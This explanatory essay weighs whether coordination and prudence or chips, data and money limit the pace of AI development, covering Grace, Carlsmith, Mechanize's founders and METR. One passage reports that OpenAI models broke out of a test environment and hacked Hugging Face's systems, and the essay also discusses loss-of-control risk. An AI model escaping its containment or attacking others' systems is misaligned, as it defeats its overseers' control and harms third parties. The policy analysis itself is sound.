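# How far coordination and prudence, rather than technical capability, limit the pace of AI development

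## What can limit the pace of AI development

The pace of AI development is the speed at which the capabilities of frontier AI, the most capable general AI systems at a given time, improve. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, do most of the work of building these systems and their successors, with several Chinese developers some months behind. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests of ability into a single scale. According to its *Trends in AI*, the best score on that scale has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. People disagree about what determines the pace. Some point to chips, electricity and money, some to competition, and others to how cautious the people in charge are and how well they can agree to be cautious together.

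If every leading developer wanted to go twice as fast, they would still lack much of the computing capacity they would need. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train a frontier language model has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so doubling that rate of growth would mean twenty-five-fold a year. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year. A data centre that draws a gigawatt, roughly the consumption of a million American homes, takes about two years to build, and developers' desire to move faster would not shorten that by much.

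If all AI developers wanted to go half as fast, they could do it without inventing anything, by leaving chips idle or giving them other work. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes one approach, in which companies move computing power from capabilities research to serving customers and safety research, while an independent auditor checks what they disclose. The obstacle is that each developer needs some assurance that the others will slow down too. At a staff meeting, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, raised the idea of a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Siddiqui added that consensus might be hard to reach.

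AI development could also slow without anyone choosing it, so a slower pace would not by itself be evidence that anyone had become more careful. The leading developers have increased their computing power faster than the world total has grown, by taking a growing share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that this cannot continue once they hold most of the total. Growth in their computing power would then fall from about 2.3 doublings a year towards the rate for all chips, which is 1.3 if both of today's trends hold.

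### The inputs to progress

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes frontier progress to compute, algorithmic advances and data. All three depend on money and researchers.

Compute means the specialised chips that developers use to train and run AI systems, and the calculations those chips perform. More compute allows larger models and more training data. Algorithmic progress means improvements in method that give the same capability for less compute. Researchers often multiply the two and call the result "effective compute". If a developer doubles its chips and finds a method that needs a third as much compute for the same capability, its effective compute grows sixfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that the term "algorithmic progress" can mislead, because much of what people measure as algorithmic progress may come from better data.

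Training data includes text, images and, increasingly, material that AI systems generate for training. Developers pay outside suppliers billions of dollars a year for data, compared with tens of billions for compute, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. Developers need funding for chips, data and researchers, and investors keep providing it only while they expect a return. Researchers decide which ideas to try, though AI systems now do part of their work. If AI systems do enough of the work of building better AI systems, a process called recursive self-improvement, the supply of human researchers will matter less.

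These inputs depend on one another. Testing a new training method requires experiments, and experiments use chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that restricting compute may therefore slow algorithmic progress as well. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives a rough estimate of the combined effect of less compute and slower algorithmic progress. If the growth of compute fell by half, growth in the length of task that AI can complete would also fall by about half, or by about 45% if the number of researchers kept growing as before.

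### The binding constraint

A binding constraint is the limit that currently holds back the pace of development, so loosening it would speed development up. Teaching material from Stanford University compares the inputs to a data centre to a chain. A data centre needs chips, memory, electricity and network links, and usable compute grows only as fast as the weakest of them allows, so extra chips go unused where electricity is short.

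The chain analogy is exact only when one input cannot substitute for another. Economists use a more general measure, elasticity, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines as the percentage change in an output that follows from a one-percent change in one input, with the other inputs fixed. Elasticity is high for an input that strongly limits output and near zero for one in surplus. Between these extremes, several inputs can each slow the pace a little, so that no single one is the constraint.

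Nobody knows for certain how well research labour can replace compute in AI research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives two conflicting estimates. In the baseline model, labour and compute are strong substitutes. In the alternative, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, labour can hardly replace compute at all. If the alternative is right, a million AI researchers would achieve little extra without more chips.

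Restraint is a limit of another kind, because it consists of decisions. An invented example shows how it combines with engineering. Say that the available chips, methods, data, money and people would let capabilities rise by 12 points a year on some scale, and that the caution of developers, the law and any agreements between them would together permit 20. The actual pace is 12. Tightening the rules from 20 to 15 changes nothing except the paperwork. If the rules permit only 8, the pace is 8, and now extra chips change nothing. In general:

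actual pace = the lower of (what engineering allows, what restraint allows)

A safety rule can therefore be expensive to follow without slowing development. It can also start to slow development even if nobody changes it. If AI systems took over enough of the research to raise the engineering figure from 12 to 30, the existing limit of 20 would hold the pace down.

### Three claims that people run together

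"Restraint limits the pace of AI" can mean that it does so now, that it could, or that it should. In the example, the first meaning is that the restraint figure is already below the engineering figure. The second is that some set of decisions people could make would bring it below. The third is that the slower pace would be worthwhile despite its drawbacks, which include delays to medical and economic benefits.

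Whether restraint limits the pace of AI development now, whether it could, and whether it should are separate questions that need different evidence. The first depends on what developers have done and what they would have done otherwise. The second depends on politics and on verification, which means checking that the parties to an agreement are keeping it. The third depends on the size of the risks and on what people value. These questions are easy to confuse. Developers may be able to slow down even though none has slowed down much, and their ability to slow down would not show that their choices, rather than their chips, limit the current pace.

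The phrase "coordination is the bottleneck" can also mislead. People who use it often mean that AI is moving so fast because there is too little coordination. That is a claim about what could slow AI development, and it can be true even if engineering is what limits the pace today.

Proposals for slowing AI development differ in how far they would go. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants a slower pace. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international deal. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an AI-driven explosion in capabilities by about a year, which they think is most likely too little.

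### Prudence and coordination

Prudence is a willingness to give up speed or gain to lower a risk, and one actor can exercise it alone. Coordination means that several actors adjust their behavior to one another's, through agreements, laws or mutual expectations.

Twice in the second half of 2026, an AI developer slowed down out of prudence without coordinating with others. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" by pausing some of its training for two weeks (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*). In November, Anthropic delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and its alignment, that is, how reliably the model acts as its makers intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused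 For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement, in which Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

Actors can also coordinate without prudence. Firms in a cartel might agree to delay a costly upgrade to protect their profits, with no thought of danger. Allied governments might pool their chips to build AI sooner, in which case coordination speeds up development. And a company that isn't cautious will still slow down if a law requires it and its competitors to do so.

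The difference matters because the frontier is wherever the most capable system is. On the same invented scale, developer A stands at 103 and developer B at 100, and engineering would let either gain 12 points a year. A decides to gain only 6, while B carries on at 12. The frontier rises at half speed for six months, until B draws level at 106. It then rises at 12 a year again, with A behind it. Using a lead over a rival to slow down for safety without falling behind is called burning a lead, and A's lead lasted half a year. A developer can slow itself for as long as it likes, but it slows the frontier only while its lead lasts or if others follow. This is why Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, sorts his proposals by how many parties each one needs. Anthropic could admit outside evaluators on its own. Limits on the rate of progress need the other companies in democratic countries,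 and some forms of that coordination are legally difficult without government help. The widest step needs authoritarian governments as well.

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. Three of its terms describe when people can be expected to show restraint together.

An *equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no actor gains by changing its own choice alone. Everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the right. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone.

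In a *prisoner's dilemma*, the police question two suspects separately, and each gets a lighter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does. So both inform, and both end up worse off than if neither had. Good intentions do not help much, and the usual remedy is an outside penalty or reward that changes what each stands to gain.

In a *stag hunt*, two hunters can bring down a stag if they work together, while either can catch a hare alone. Each does best by hunting the stag if the other does, and by chasing a hare otherwise. There are two equilibria, and which one they reach depends on what each hunter expects the other to do.

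### Development and adoption

The pace of development is distinct from the pace of adoption, which is how fast people and firms start using AI. Cunningham and colleagues make a related distinction about research itself. People may go on doing a job after AI can do it as well and as cheaply, because new methods spread slowly or regulation hinders the change.

AI development can slow without slowing adoption, and the reverse is also true. OpenAI kept working on products for customers during its training pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). A few weeks later, the company stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because, Siddiqui reported, it was short of computing capacity. That limited adoption for a reason unrelated to caution. Development and adoption also compete for the same chips. In Larsen and Dean's example of their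 proposal, the share of a company's compute used for capabilities research drops from 64% to 19%, and the share used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%. This would slow development and give adoption more room to grow. Over a longer period, though, adoption supports development, because revenue from customers helps pay for the next round of training.

### Why the pace matters for catastrophic risk

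Most calls for restraint stem from worry about loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. Preventing this takes research. If a safety problem needs four years of work and the systems that make it dangerous are two years away, only half the work will be done when they arrive. Halving the pace of AI development would leave enough time to finish it. This is the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's basic case for capability restraint, which means deliberately developing AI more slowly than possible for the sake of safety.

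Extra time helps only if researchers can use it well. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because that year's models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. He now believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland thinks many years are necessary. AI systems can also do some of the safety research, so faster AI development may speed up safety work, though safety work may still not keep pace.

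Engineering limits also affect the risk. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project expected people to lose control of AI within a couple of years unless the companies slow down substantially. Much of that fear comes from the possibility that AI systems will improve themselves enormously within three years on a roughly fixed stock of chips and data. Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gave this only a 10–20% chance. If he is right, scarce chips and data will probably cause some of the slowdown that Kokotajlo wants people to choose.

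Four views of what sets the pace of AI development have serious defenders. The first is that better coordination and more caution would slow development considerably, and that a wiser world would already be going slower. The second is that engineering and economics set the pace, whatever people say about caution. The third is that competition mainly sets the pace, forcing developers to go fast even when they would prefer not to. The fourth is that rivals can slow down without an agreement, because a developer that fears catastrophe may have reason to hold back as long as it expects the others to do the same.

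## The view that better coordination and more caution would slow AI development

On this view, the world has enough skill to build very capable AI but too little collective wisdom to choose how fast to build it. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, first made the full case in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), published that December, three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. She wrote it for people who already feared that AI could wipe out humanity. Most of those she knew tried not to speed AI up but dismissed the idea of actively slowing it down.

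### Why Grace thought people had dismissed the idea too early

Grace tells the history as a dialogue. Some people fear that AI will kill everyone, so they try to design a godlike, perfectly good AI. After 15 years they find this too hard and give up. When somebody suggests not building the dangerous AI instead, they answer that this would require coordinating a great many people, which they consider a delusional hope.

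She criticizes people who worry about AI for working hard on enormous technical problems while avoiding enormous political ones. She accepts that slowing AI down would not be easy, but thinks it far from obvious that it would be much harder than the alternative, which is to design an acceptably safe machine capable of taking over the world before anyone else builds an unsafe one.

Some of the objections to slowing AI that Grace heard were strategic. One was that a slowdown in the United States might hand the lead to China or to a careless company. Grace replies that the value of winning a race depends on the odds of surviving it. Racing makes sense if catastrophe is unlikely and never does if catastrophe is nearly certain, while in between the best choice depends on what the others do. Another objection was that campaigning for a slowdown might turn AI researchers against the people who worry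 about safety. Grace notes that many AI researchers share that worry. In surveys of machine learning researchers, the median respondent put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5–10%.

Other reasons were more emotional. Some people hoped that AI would arrive in time to extend their own lives, and some disliked sounding like Luddites. Others thought of sabotage or terrorism as soon as they heard the words "slow down". Grace also suspected that people tend to treat every force as either overwhelming or nonexistent. They call a regulation worthless if it would miss some dangerous projects, and they count a temporary delay as no delay, even though a two-year delay would allow two more years of safety research.

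### Ways to slow down short of a ban

Grace uses "slowing down" to mean a fall in the general rate of progress, a shift of effort from dangerous work to safer work, or a halt to particular kinds of work until people have good reason to think them safe. She lists several ways to do this. Researchers and investors can decline to advance the most dangerous work and try to persuade colleagues, funders and chip makers to do the same. Researchers who think their own work might kill everyone can organise and collectively refuse to do it. Laboratories can publish less of the work that helps their rivals, or decide in advance when they would suspend a line of research. Governments can restrict the production and sale of AI chips. Journals could certify that a result exists, and who found it first, while withholding the details. The physicist Leo Szilárd and his colleagues arranged something similar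 in the 1940s to keep nuclear research from helping Germany.

Grace thinks much of this could happen without a world government or even a treaty. She points out that almost nobody eats sand, because people everywhere can see it would do them no good. If building a certain kind of AI would probably kill its builders, accurate information might deter them in the same way. Where information wasn't enough, stigma might help, and so might similar laws that different countries adopted separately. She also thinks economic pressure to develop a technology is weaker than people suppose, and lists medical, nuclear and genetic technologies that societies have held back.

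The sand comparison leaves out what makes AI tempting. One reader of the essay objected that each new system is only slightly better than the last, and that most such steps bring benefits and no disaster. Nobody knows which step would be fatal. Developers who agree that AI will eventually become deadly can still disagree about whether the next model will be, and the most optimistic of them will build it.

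Miles Brundage, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, thought the list mixed very different things, many of them already under way. He said so the next day in a comment on *Katja Grace* (peterhartree, 2022), a forum post that linked to the essay. He would use "slowing down AI" only for lowering the rate at which the world's best or average AI capabilities improve, whether or not anyone deploys them. The criticism is fair, because a company that adopts better safety practices or holds a finished model back from customers may reduce danger without changing the pace.

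Brundage also questioned whether speed was the problem. He thought the main thing limiting safety at the time was a shortage of good ideas and of people to carry them out, more than companies' choices between safety and speed. If he was right, companies could become much safer without slowing down, and slowing down might achieve little by itself. It would still give people time to enter the field and test ideas.

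Another reader asked Brundage whether holding back products would slow research by cutting its funding. He doubted it would slow research much, because chips had become cheaper largely for other reasons, including demand from video games, and laboratories did not depend heavily on income from their most powerful models. He warned that this might change, and it has, since customer revenue now helps pay for each round of training. A limit on selling frontier models would therefore probably slow development more today than it would have in 2022.

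Grace guessed that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI laboratories might be enough for a decent slowdown, but admitted that she had little evidence. Events since then are discouraging. Amodei wants a slower pace and Altman has floated a joint pause, yet their companies have announced interruptions lasting only weeks. They are just two of the ten leaders, though, and each still has to consider the other eight. Grace leaned towards thinking that some efforts to slow AI were a good idea, but said she could go either way and mainly wanted people to think about it.

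### Carlsmith's three security factors

Grace showed that people had neglected restraint without saying much about how it fits with the other things that safety requires. Carlsmith (2025), in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, supplies that account. He separates the difficulty of keeping advanced AI under control, which nature fixes and nobody yet knows, from the competence with which civilization responds, which is largely up to people. The overall chance of avoiding disaster combines the two:

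chance of success = the sum, over every possible level of difficulty, of (chance that the problem is that hard × chance that civilization copes if it is)

As an invented example, suppose there is a 60% chance that the problem is easy and civilization has a 90% chance of coping, and a 40% chance that it is hard and civilization has only a 20% chance. The overall chance of success is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 62%. If better coordination raised the chance of coping in the hard case from 20% to 50%, the total would rise to 74% without the problem becoming any easier. The example shows why Carlsmith wants to raise competence where it does the most good and doesn't insist on a guarantee against every possible danger.

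Competence depends on three "security factors". *Safety progress* is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely. *Risk evaluation* is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given kind of development is. *Capability restraint* is the ability to steer AI development or hold it back when safety requires it. Carlsmith compares AI development to exploring a dark cave partly covered in toxic slime, which gives off poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts the slime safely (safety progress) and a weak flashlight for finding it (risk evaluation), and they must also be able to stand still until the slime has melted (capability restraint).

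The aim is for a developer to keep the most capable system it has built within its "safety range", the most capable system it could build safely. On the invented scale used earlier, suppose the best system is at 100 and the safety range reaches 104. If capabilities rise by 12 points a year and the safety range by 6, development becomes unsafe after eight months. It stays safe if safety research goes twice as fast, or if capabilities slow to 6 points a year. Poor risk evaluation can undo this. At the original rates, developers who wrongly believe the range reaches 110 will think they have twenty months, and will unknowingly spend the last twelve in danger.

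The three factors depend on what Carlsmith calls "backdrop capacity", the general health of a civilization. It includes the quality of public debate, the trustworthiness of institutions, the ability to settle conflicts, and virtues such as wisdom and prudence. A society could be excellent at engineering and poor at all of these. Still, the claim that wisdom is scarce and skill is not applies much better to restraint than to safety progress, which depends on a kind of technical skill that is also scarce. Carlsmith rejects some campaigners' advice to abandon technical safety research and work only for a ban.

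### What a wiser civilization would do

Carlsmith wrote about restraint again in a March 2026 essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He discloses that he works at Anthropic, a move he had announced the previous November, and says he speaks only for himself. He mainly argues that a wiser and more coordinated civilization would probably use quite a lot of restraint in building advanced AI, especially as AI systems came close to transforming the world.

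Carlsmith first challenges people who oppose slowing AI development even though they accept that, in some realistic situations, humanity survives only by slowing it considerably. In those situations, he says, their plan is to die. This is a good reply to anyone who rules out restraint in advance. It is weaker against someone who thinks such situations are rare and that attempts at restraint would often do harm, for instance by concentrating power. Carlsmith accepts that the danger of failing to slow down has to be weighed against the danger of trying to.

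To find out what prudence would recommend, he imagines a world in which every developer complies, leaders start and end a slowdown for good reasons, and the only drawback is the delay itself. He expects that such a world would hold back superintelligence for several years while people learned how to make it safe. This world has the same chips and methods as the real one, and control is just as hard, so any difference in pace comes from judgment and coordination. This is what defenders of the view mean when they call judgment and coordination scarce. The thought experiment can't show how much of the difference real institutions could make up.

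Carlsmith is more confident that people should be able to slow AI development than that they should do so at any particular moment. He calls developing this ability "building the brakes". Some readers made a similar point to Grace in 2022. One guessed that an extra year with much more advanced systems to study might be worth ten times as much to safety research as an extra year in 2022. Governments would also be more willing to act once the dangers were obvious. If that is right, early work should focus on preparation, such as developing inspection methods and legal powers, and most of the slowing should come later.

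### Restraint alone and restraint together

A single developer can restrain itself by using up its lead to go slower while it is still ahead. It can also drop out of the race, slowing or stopping even though others will overtake it. Carlsmith gives several reasons why a developer might drop out. It might think the risks are too high, or refuse to be the one that destroys humanity even if somebody else will. It might want to take some pressure off its rivals, or to act as it hopes everyone in its position would. Dropping out could also let it spend more of its resources on safety research that benefits everybody.

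A company can restrain itself without anyone's permission and without creating a new authority with power over AI. But if every company speeds up to gain a lead that it can later use to slow down, the leads will be short. If one developer drops out, the danger from the remaining developers persists. Critics of slowing down add that the most careful companies are the most likely to respond to pressure, so a campaign that works only on them could leave careless companies to develop the most advanced AI.

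For these reasons Carlsmith puts more weight on collective restraint, in which several developers slow down because of their dealings with one another or with an outside authority such as a government. He is most hopeful about regulation within a single country. It is part of a government's ordinary work to solve coordination problems that private firms can't, and a law can bind all of a country's developers at once. He thinks it is reasonable to bar a company from proceeding until a neutral body certifies that it meets clear safety standards, based on evidence at least as detailed as regulators require for nuclear power or commercial flight. Even so, he describes himself as fairly pessimistic in absolute terms.

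Countries have no government above them, and Carlsmith isn't sure they should. They can build on existing treaties, inspectorates and export controls. He thinks the hardest problems are that governments could keep improving algorithms in secret and would be reluctant to show rivals how their own systems work.

### Approving the next step

Most discussion of a pause is about how to stop AI development, which Carlsmith calls "red-lighting". He thinks a system of restraint also needs "greenlighting", a way to approve the next stage of development once it is safe enough. He doubts that an international halt could last for decades, so researchers need to make progress during it. That requires letting them, and AI systems working for them, study real AI systems while the restrictions apply. He also expects more countries to accept restrictions that include a process for approving further development.

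Within one country, the procedure could resemble the licensing of aircraft. A company that wanted to take a potentially dangerous step would submit a safety case to a government body that builds no AI of its own and protects the company's secrets. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the step is acceptably safe. If the body approved, the company would go ahead and face the same kind of test at the next level of capability. Companies would continue to compete throughout. The standards could change, for example if unlicensed projects elsewhere were catching up.

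A licensing system differs a good deal from one long pause followed by a return to racing, because the pace would depend on how quickly developers could show that each step was safe. The shortage of ideas and people that Brundage described would then hold back capabilities as well as safety, so companies would have a commercial reason to address it. Carlsmith concedes that a plain demand to shut everything down is simpler and may be closer to what many supporters of restraint want. He also allows that a halt with no plan for approvals could be worth having if the danger were extreme.

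### Political will

Carlsmith calls widespread political will the "first and most central bottleneck" to serious restraint. Governments already have leverage over frontier AI, because it depends on large data centres and on chips that pass through a handful of companies, such as the Dutch equipment maker ASML and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. But they are not determined enough to use that leverage for safety. AI systems might help people negotiate and monitor an agreement, but Carlsmith doubts that they could help as much with a political problem as with a technical one.

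He expects that political will could change quickly as AI starts to transform the world, because AI's power will become harder to deny, evidence of particular dangers will accumulate, and more people will feel the effects in their own lives. Grace had made a similar argument, noting how many people changed their minds about Covid-19 in February 2020. She inferred that even one year's delay could be valuable, since it might give the public time to demand another year. OpenAI's two-week slowdown after the Hugging Face attack is a very small example of this pattern.

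To show how much effort might be possible, Carlsmith borrows a comparison from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent advocates of a ban on superintelligence. In the Second World War, the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people and spent about six trillion of today's dollars. The comparison shows that frightened governments can act on a vast scale, but it is much weaker evidence that they can agree to hold back. The Allies had a visible enemy and spent the money on building weapons faster than that enemy could, so a government equally alarmed about AI might decide to build it before its rivals do.

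Political will can also rest on poor reasons. A reviewer who had read Grace's essay in draft later ranked it among the most important posts of 2022, and observed that many people concerned with AI safety had taken up the idea of slowing AI around the time it appeared. The reviewer was unsure that this had done good, because many of the arguments that won public support, about lost jobs, copyright and disinformation, would count equally against many useful technologies. The reviewer regarded technological progress as the main source of humanity's success. A movement that relied on such arguments might slow AI while making public reasoning worse.

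Grace argued that people can obstruct a field without understanding it, and that ignorant regulations slow things down every day. That may be true of stopping AI development, but the system Carlsmith wants would require officials to understand the field well enough to tell a safe step from a dangerous one and let the safe one through. If the world lacks collective wisdom, a campaign that sacrifices clear thinking to win restraint makes that problem worse.

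### What the view claims about today's pace

Defenders of this view can accept that engineering currently sets the pace of AI development. They object that very little restraint is in force. Carlsmith says the certification he favors would demand vastly more than AI companies currently have to do. In the terms used earlier, the restraint figure is usually above the engineering figure.

The much bolder claim is that companies and governments could slow AI development well below the pace that engineering allows, using powers they already have and no new technology. Carlsmith's best guess is that a large coalition of countries could control compute and be reasonably confident of preventing the most dangerous systems for at least a few years. He is far less sure that such a coalition will form, or that it could hold for decades.

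## The view that engineering and economics set the pace

Grace and Carlsmith both treat the speed of AI development as something people could choose. Their critics think that chips, money and the order in which discoveries become possible affect that speed far more than anyone's caution does. Some of these critics believe that nobody can steer technology at all. Others claim only that physical and research limits currently limit the pace, and leave open what would happen if people tried to go slower.

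### Whether technology follows a fixed course

The boldest version of this view comes from Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate the whole economy. In *The future of AI is already written*, they argue that physical constraints and economic incentives leave so few alternatives that the same technologies will arrive in much the same order whatever anyone decides. They compare humanity to a stream that eventually reaches the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way.

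Their argument starts from the fact that inventions depend on earlier ones. Nobody could build a telescope until someone had learned to grind lenses. Once the earlier inventions exist, the next follows quickly, and often several people make it at once. In 1886, Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. A German and a British engineer ran their first jet engines a month apart in 1937. GPT-4 followed its prerequisites almost as quickly. The founders estimate that enough computing power to train a model like it first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022.

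These cases are good evidence of what happens when one inventor drops out. If the German, Hans von Ohain, had given up in early 1937, the world would have waited about a month for Frank Whittle's engine. A cautious AI company that stopped work would delay the frontier only until its nearest rival caught up. But everyone in these cases was trying to succeed, so the cases don't show what happens when all the likely inventors hold back together. A list of double inventions also leaves out anything people could have invented but didn't.

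Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* supplies some of the missing cases, in which people left a technology largely unused or lost it. Craftsmen in ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but never on carts, although the Maya built a paved road more than sixty miles long. Greeks made a geared astronomical calculator in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex until at least the fourteenth century AD. Builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years.

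The Mechanize founders also point to societies that had no contact with one another. When the Spanish reached Mexico in 1519, they met a civilization that had developed separately for over 10,000 years and yet had irrigation, street grids, a concept of zero, tax officials and a standing army. The founders infer that most problems have only one efficient solution. *No True Scotland* mentions an exception, Cahokia, a city in what is now Illinois that ran a complex hierarchical society without writing. A larger weakness is that the Aztec comparison concerns which technologies appear, while the dispute about AI concerns when they appear. Writing appeared in Mexico more than two thousand years later than in Mesopotamia, so this kind of convergence is compatible with almost any pace of development.

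Ancient history may be a poor guide in either direction, since today's AI companies read one another's papers and hire one another's staff. Modern examples show more clearly what people can and can't change. According to MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability*, household refrigerators run on electric motors rather than gas because the electric power industry influenced what consumers chose. The industry determined the design, but kitchens would presumably have had refrigerators either way.

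Ilija Lichkovski, another critic, objects that influence over history is spread very unevenly. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be false and did not report it as an attack. Had he followed protocol, nuclear war might have halted technological progress for a long time. A theory that averages over millions of decisions will miss the few that matter most. Lichkovski adds that the same technology can have different effects in different societies. Printers in China had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but casting thousands of characters was so laborious that the technology changed little there. It transformed Europe, where printers needed only a few dozen Latin letters.

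Petrov's decision shows that one person can matter a great deal, but not that anyone can set the speed of a technology. The printing example comes closer to showing that, because a difference in writing systems delayed the invention's effects by centuries. In *Human agency at stake*, senyakk replies that movable type spread in the end because people needed it. The essay also cites a submarine that Cornelius Drebbel built in 1620, almost two centuries before anyone used such a vessel in combat. Engineers did not yet have the propulsion and life support to make it useful. senyakk concludes that automation is inevitable but that people still choose where, for whom and how fast to deploy it.

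### Whether "only delay" concedes the point

Barnett and colleagues say that attempts to steer technology "will only delay the inevitable". This offers an answer to whether humanity can do without advanced AI forever, but it also concedes that such attempts can slow development. Carlsmith wants several years in which to make superintelligence safe, so he could accept that advanced AI is inevitable and still argue for delaying it.

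The founders' advice implies that the pace can vary. They urge readers to hasten full automation, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. Drago makes the same observation about Karl Marx, who held that revolution was a law of history but wrote a pamphlet to bring it about.

They accept that the world has gone without human cloning for about a generation since it became feasible, but they don't count this as a success for restraint, because cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage. They attribute the restrictions on nuclear power to the availability of coal, oil and gas. They argue that restraint fails when a technology offers a quick and overwhelming advantage and has no good substitute. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s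 the United States treated strong encryption as a munition, and its controls collapsed within five years.

This claim is more careful and more plausible than the one about the stream. AI promises quick gains in almost every kind of work, so delays may well be shorter than for cloning. But the argument now depends on how much competing firms and countries gain by going first, and no longer on a fixed order of discovery. Drago complains that the theory has become impossible to refute, since its defenders can always say that a technology people did without was not important enough. Testing it would require stating in advance how large an advantage must be for the theory to apply, and how long a delay would count against it.

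AI's own history also suggests that decisions can shift the pace, and Drago gives three examples. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, although keeping it secret might have been more profitable. Donors who expected no return funded OpenAI's early work. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, which most of its staff did not expect to succeed, and huge investment followed. Drago thinks these choices brought general AI decades closer. Decades seems too much, given how soon GPT-4 followed the chips it needed, but a few years is believable. If so, other choices can presumably delay AI by as much.

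The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit finds another gap in the argument. Humanity does not act as a single coordinated agent today, but it has become somewhat more capable of acting on purpose, and a civilization that went further in that direction could choose its technological path. This is close to what Carlsmith hopes for, but it is only a possibility, and such a civilization may not exist before superintelligence does.

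### The limits that hold now

The moderate view, which does not depend on this history, is that the supply of chips, electricity, data, money and research skill is what currently limits how fast AI improves.

Epoch AI's figures on compute fit this view well. The compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, but the supply of new chips grows only 2.5-fold, so the share of new chips that one frontier developer needs doubles every year. A developer that used a tenth of new chips today would need all of them in a little over three years. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so decisions that companies have already made largely fix the supply for 2027.

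Data and methods have limits too. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, or word fragments, and expected developers to use it up between 2026 and 2032. AI-generated text can replace part of it. Another Epoch AI paper that year estimated that better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, which is nearly a threefold gain in efficiency each year. The uncertainty range for the halving time was five to fourteen months.

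Money has so far loosened these limits. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that revenue at the frontier companies it covers, which exclude Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at an annual rate of eightfold. Todd points out that more revenue pays for more compute, which leads to better products and still more revenue.

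*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a forum post by wolajacy (2026), argues that only two basic forces drive AI, the long-run improvement of chips and the short-run growth of investment. Because investors frighten easily, wolajacy concludes from this loop that a pause would probably cause an "AI winter", a long period without funding, after which AI would advance only as fast as chips improved. wolajacy means this as a warning against pausing. But if it is right, restraint can slow AI far more than supporters of the engineering view usually allow, and the difficulty is slowing down a little without stopping. The argument leaves out better methods, which also drive progress. And a slowdown that let companies keep selling their existing models, as Larsen and Dean propose, would protect much of the revenue.

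### How much AI is speeding up its own development

Research labour used to be the slowest input to grow, because training a good researcher takes years. AI systems may be removing that limit. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining whether this was happening at Anthropic. It reviewed computing records, staff numbers and unreleased models' test scores, and held about fifteen interviews.

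METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main measurement, which used an internal version of Epoch AI's capability scale, put the rate at 1.9 times the earlier one, though METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two explanations for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, or Anthropic may tune its models to such tests less than its rivals do.

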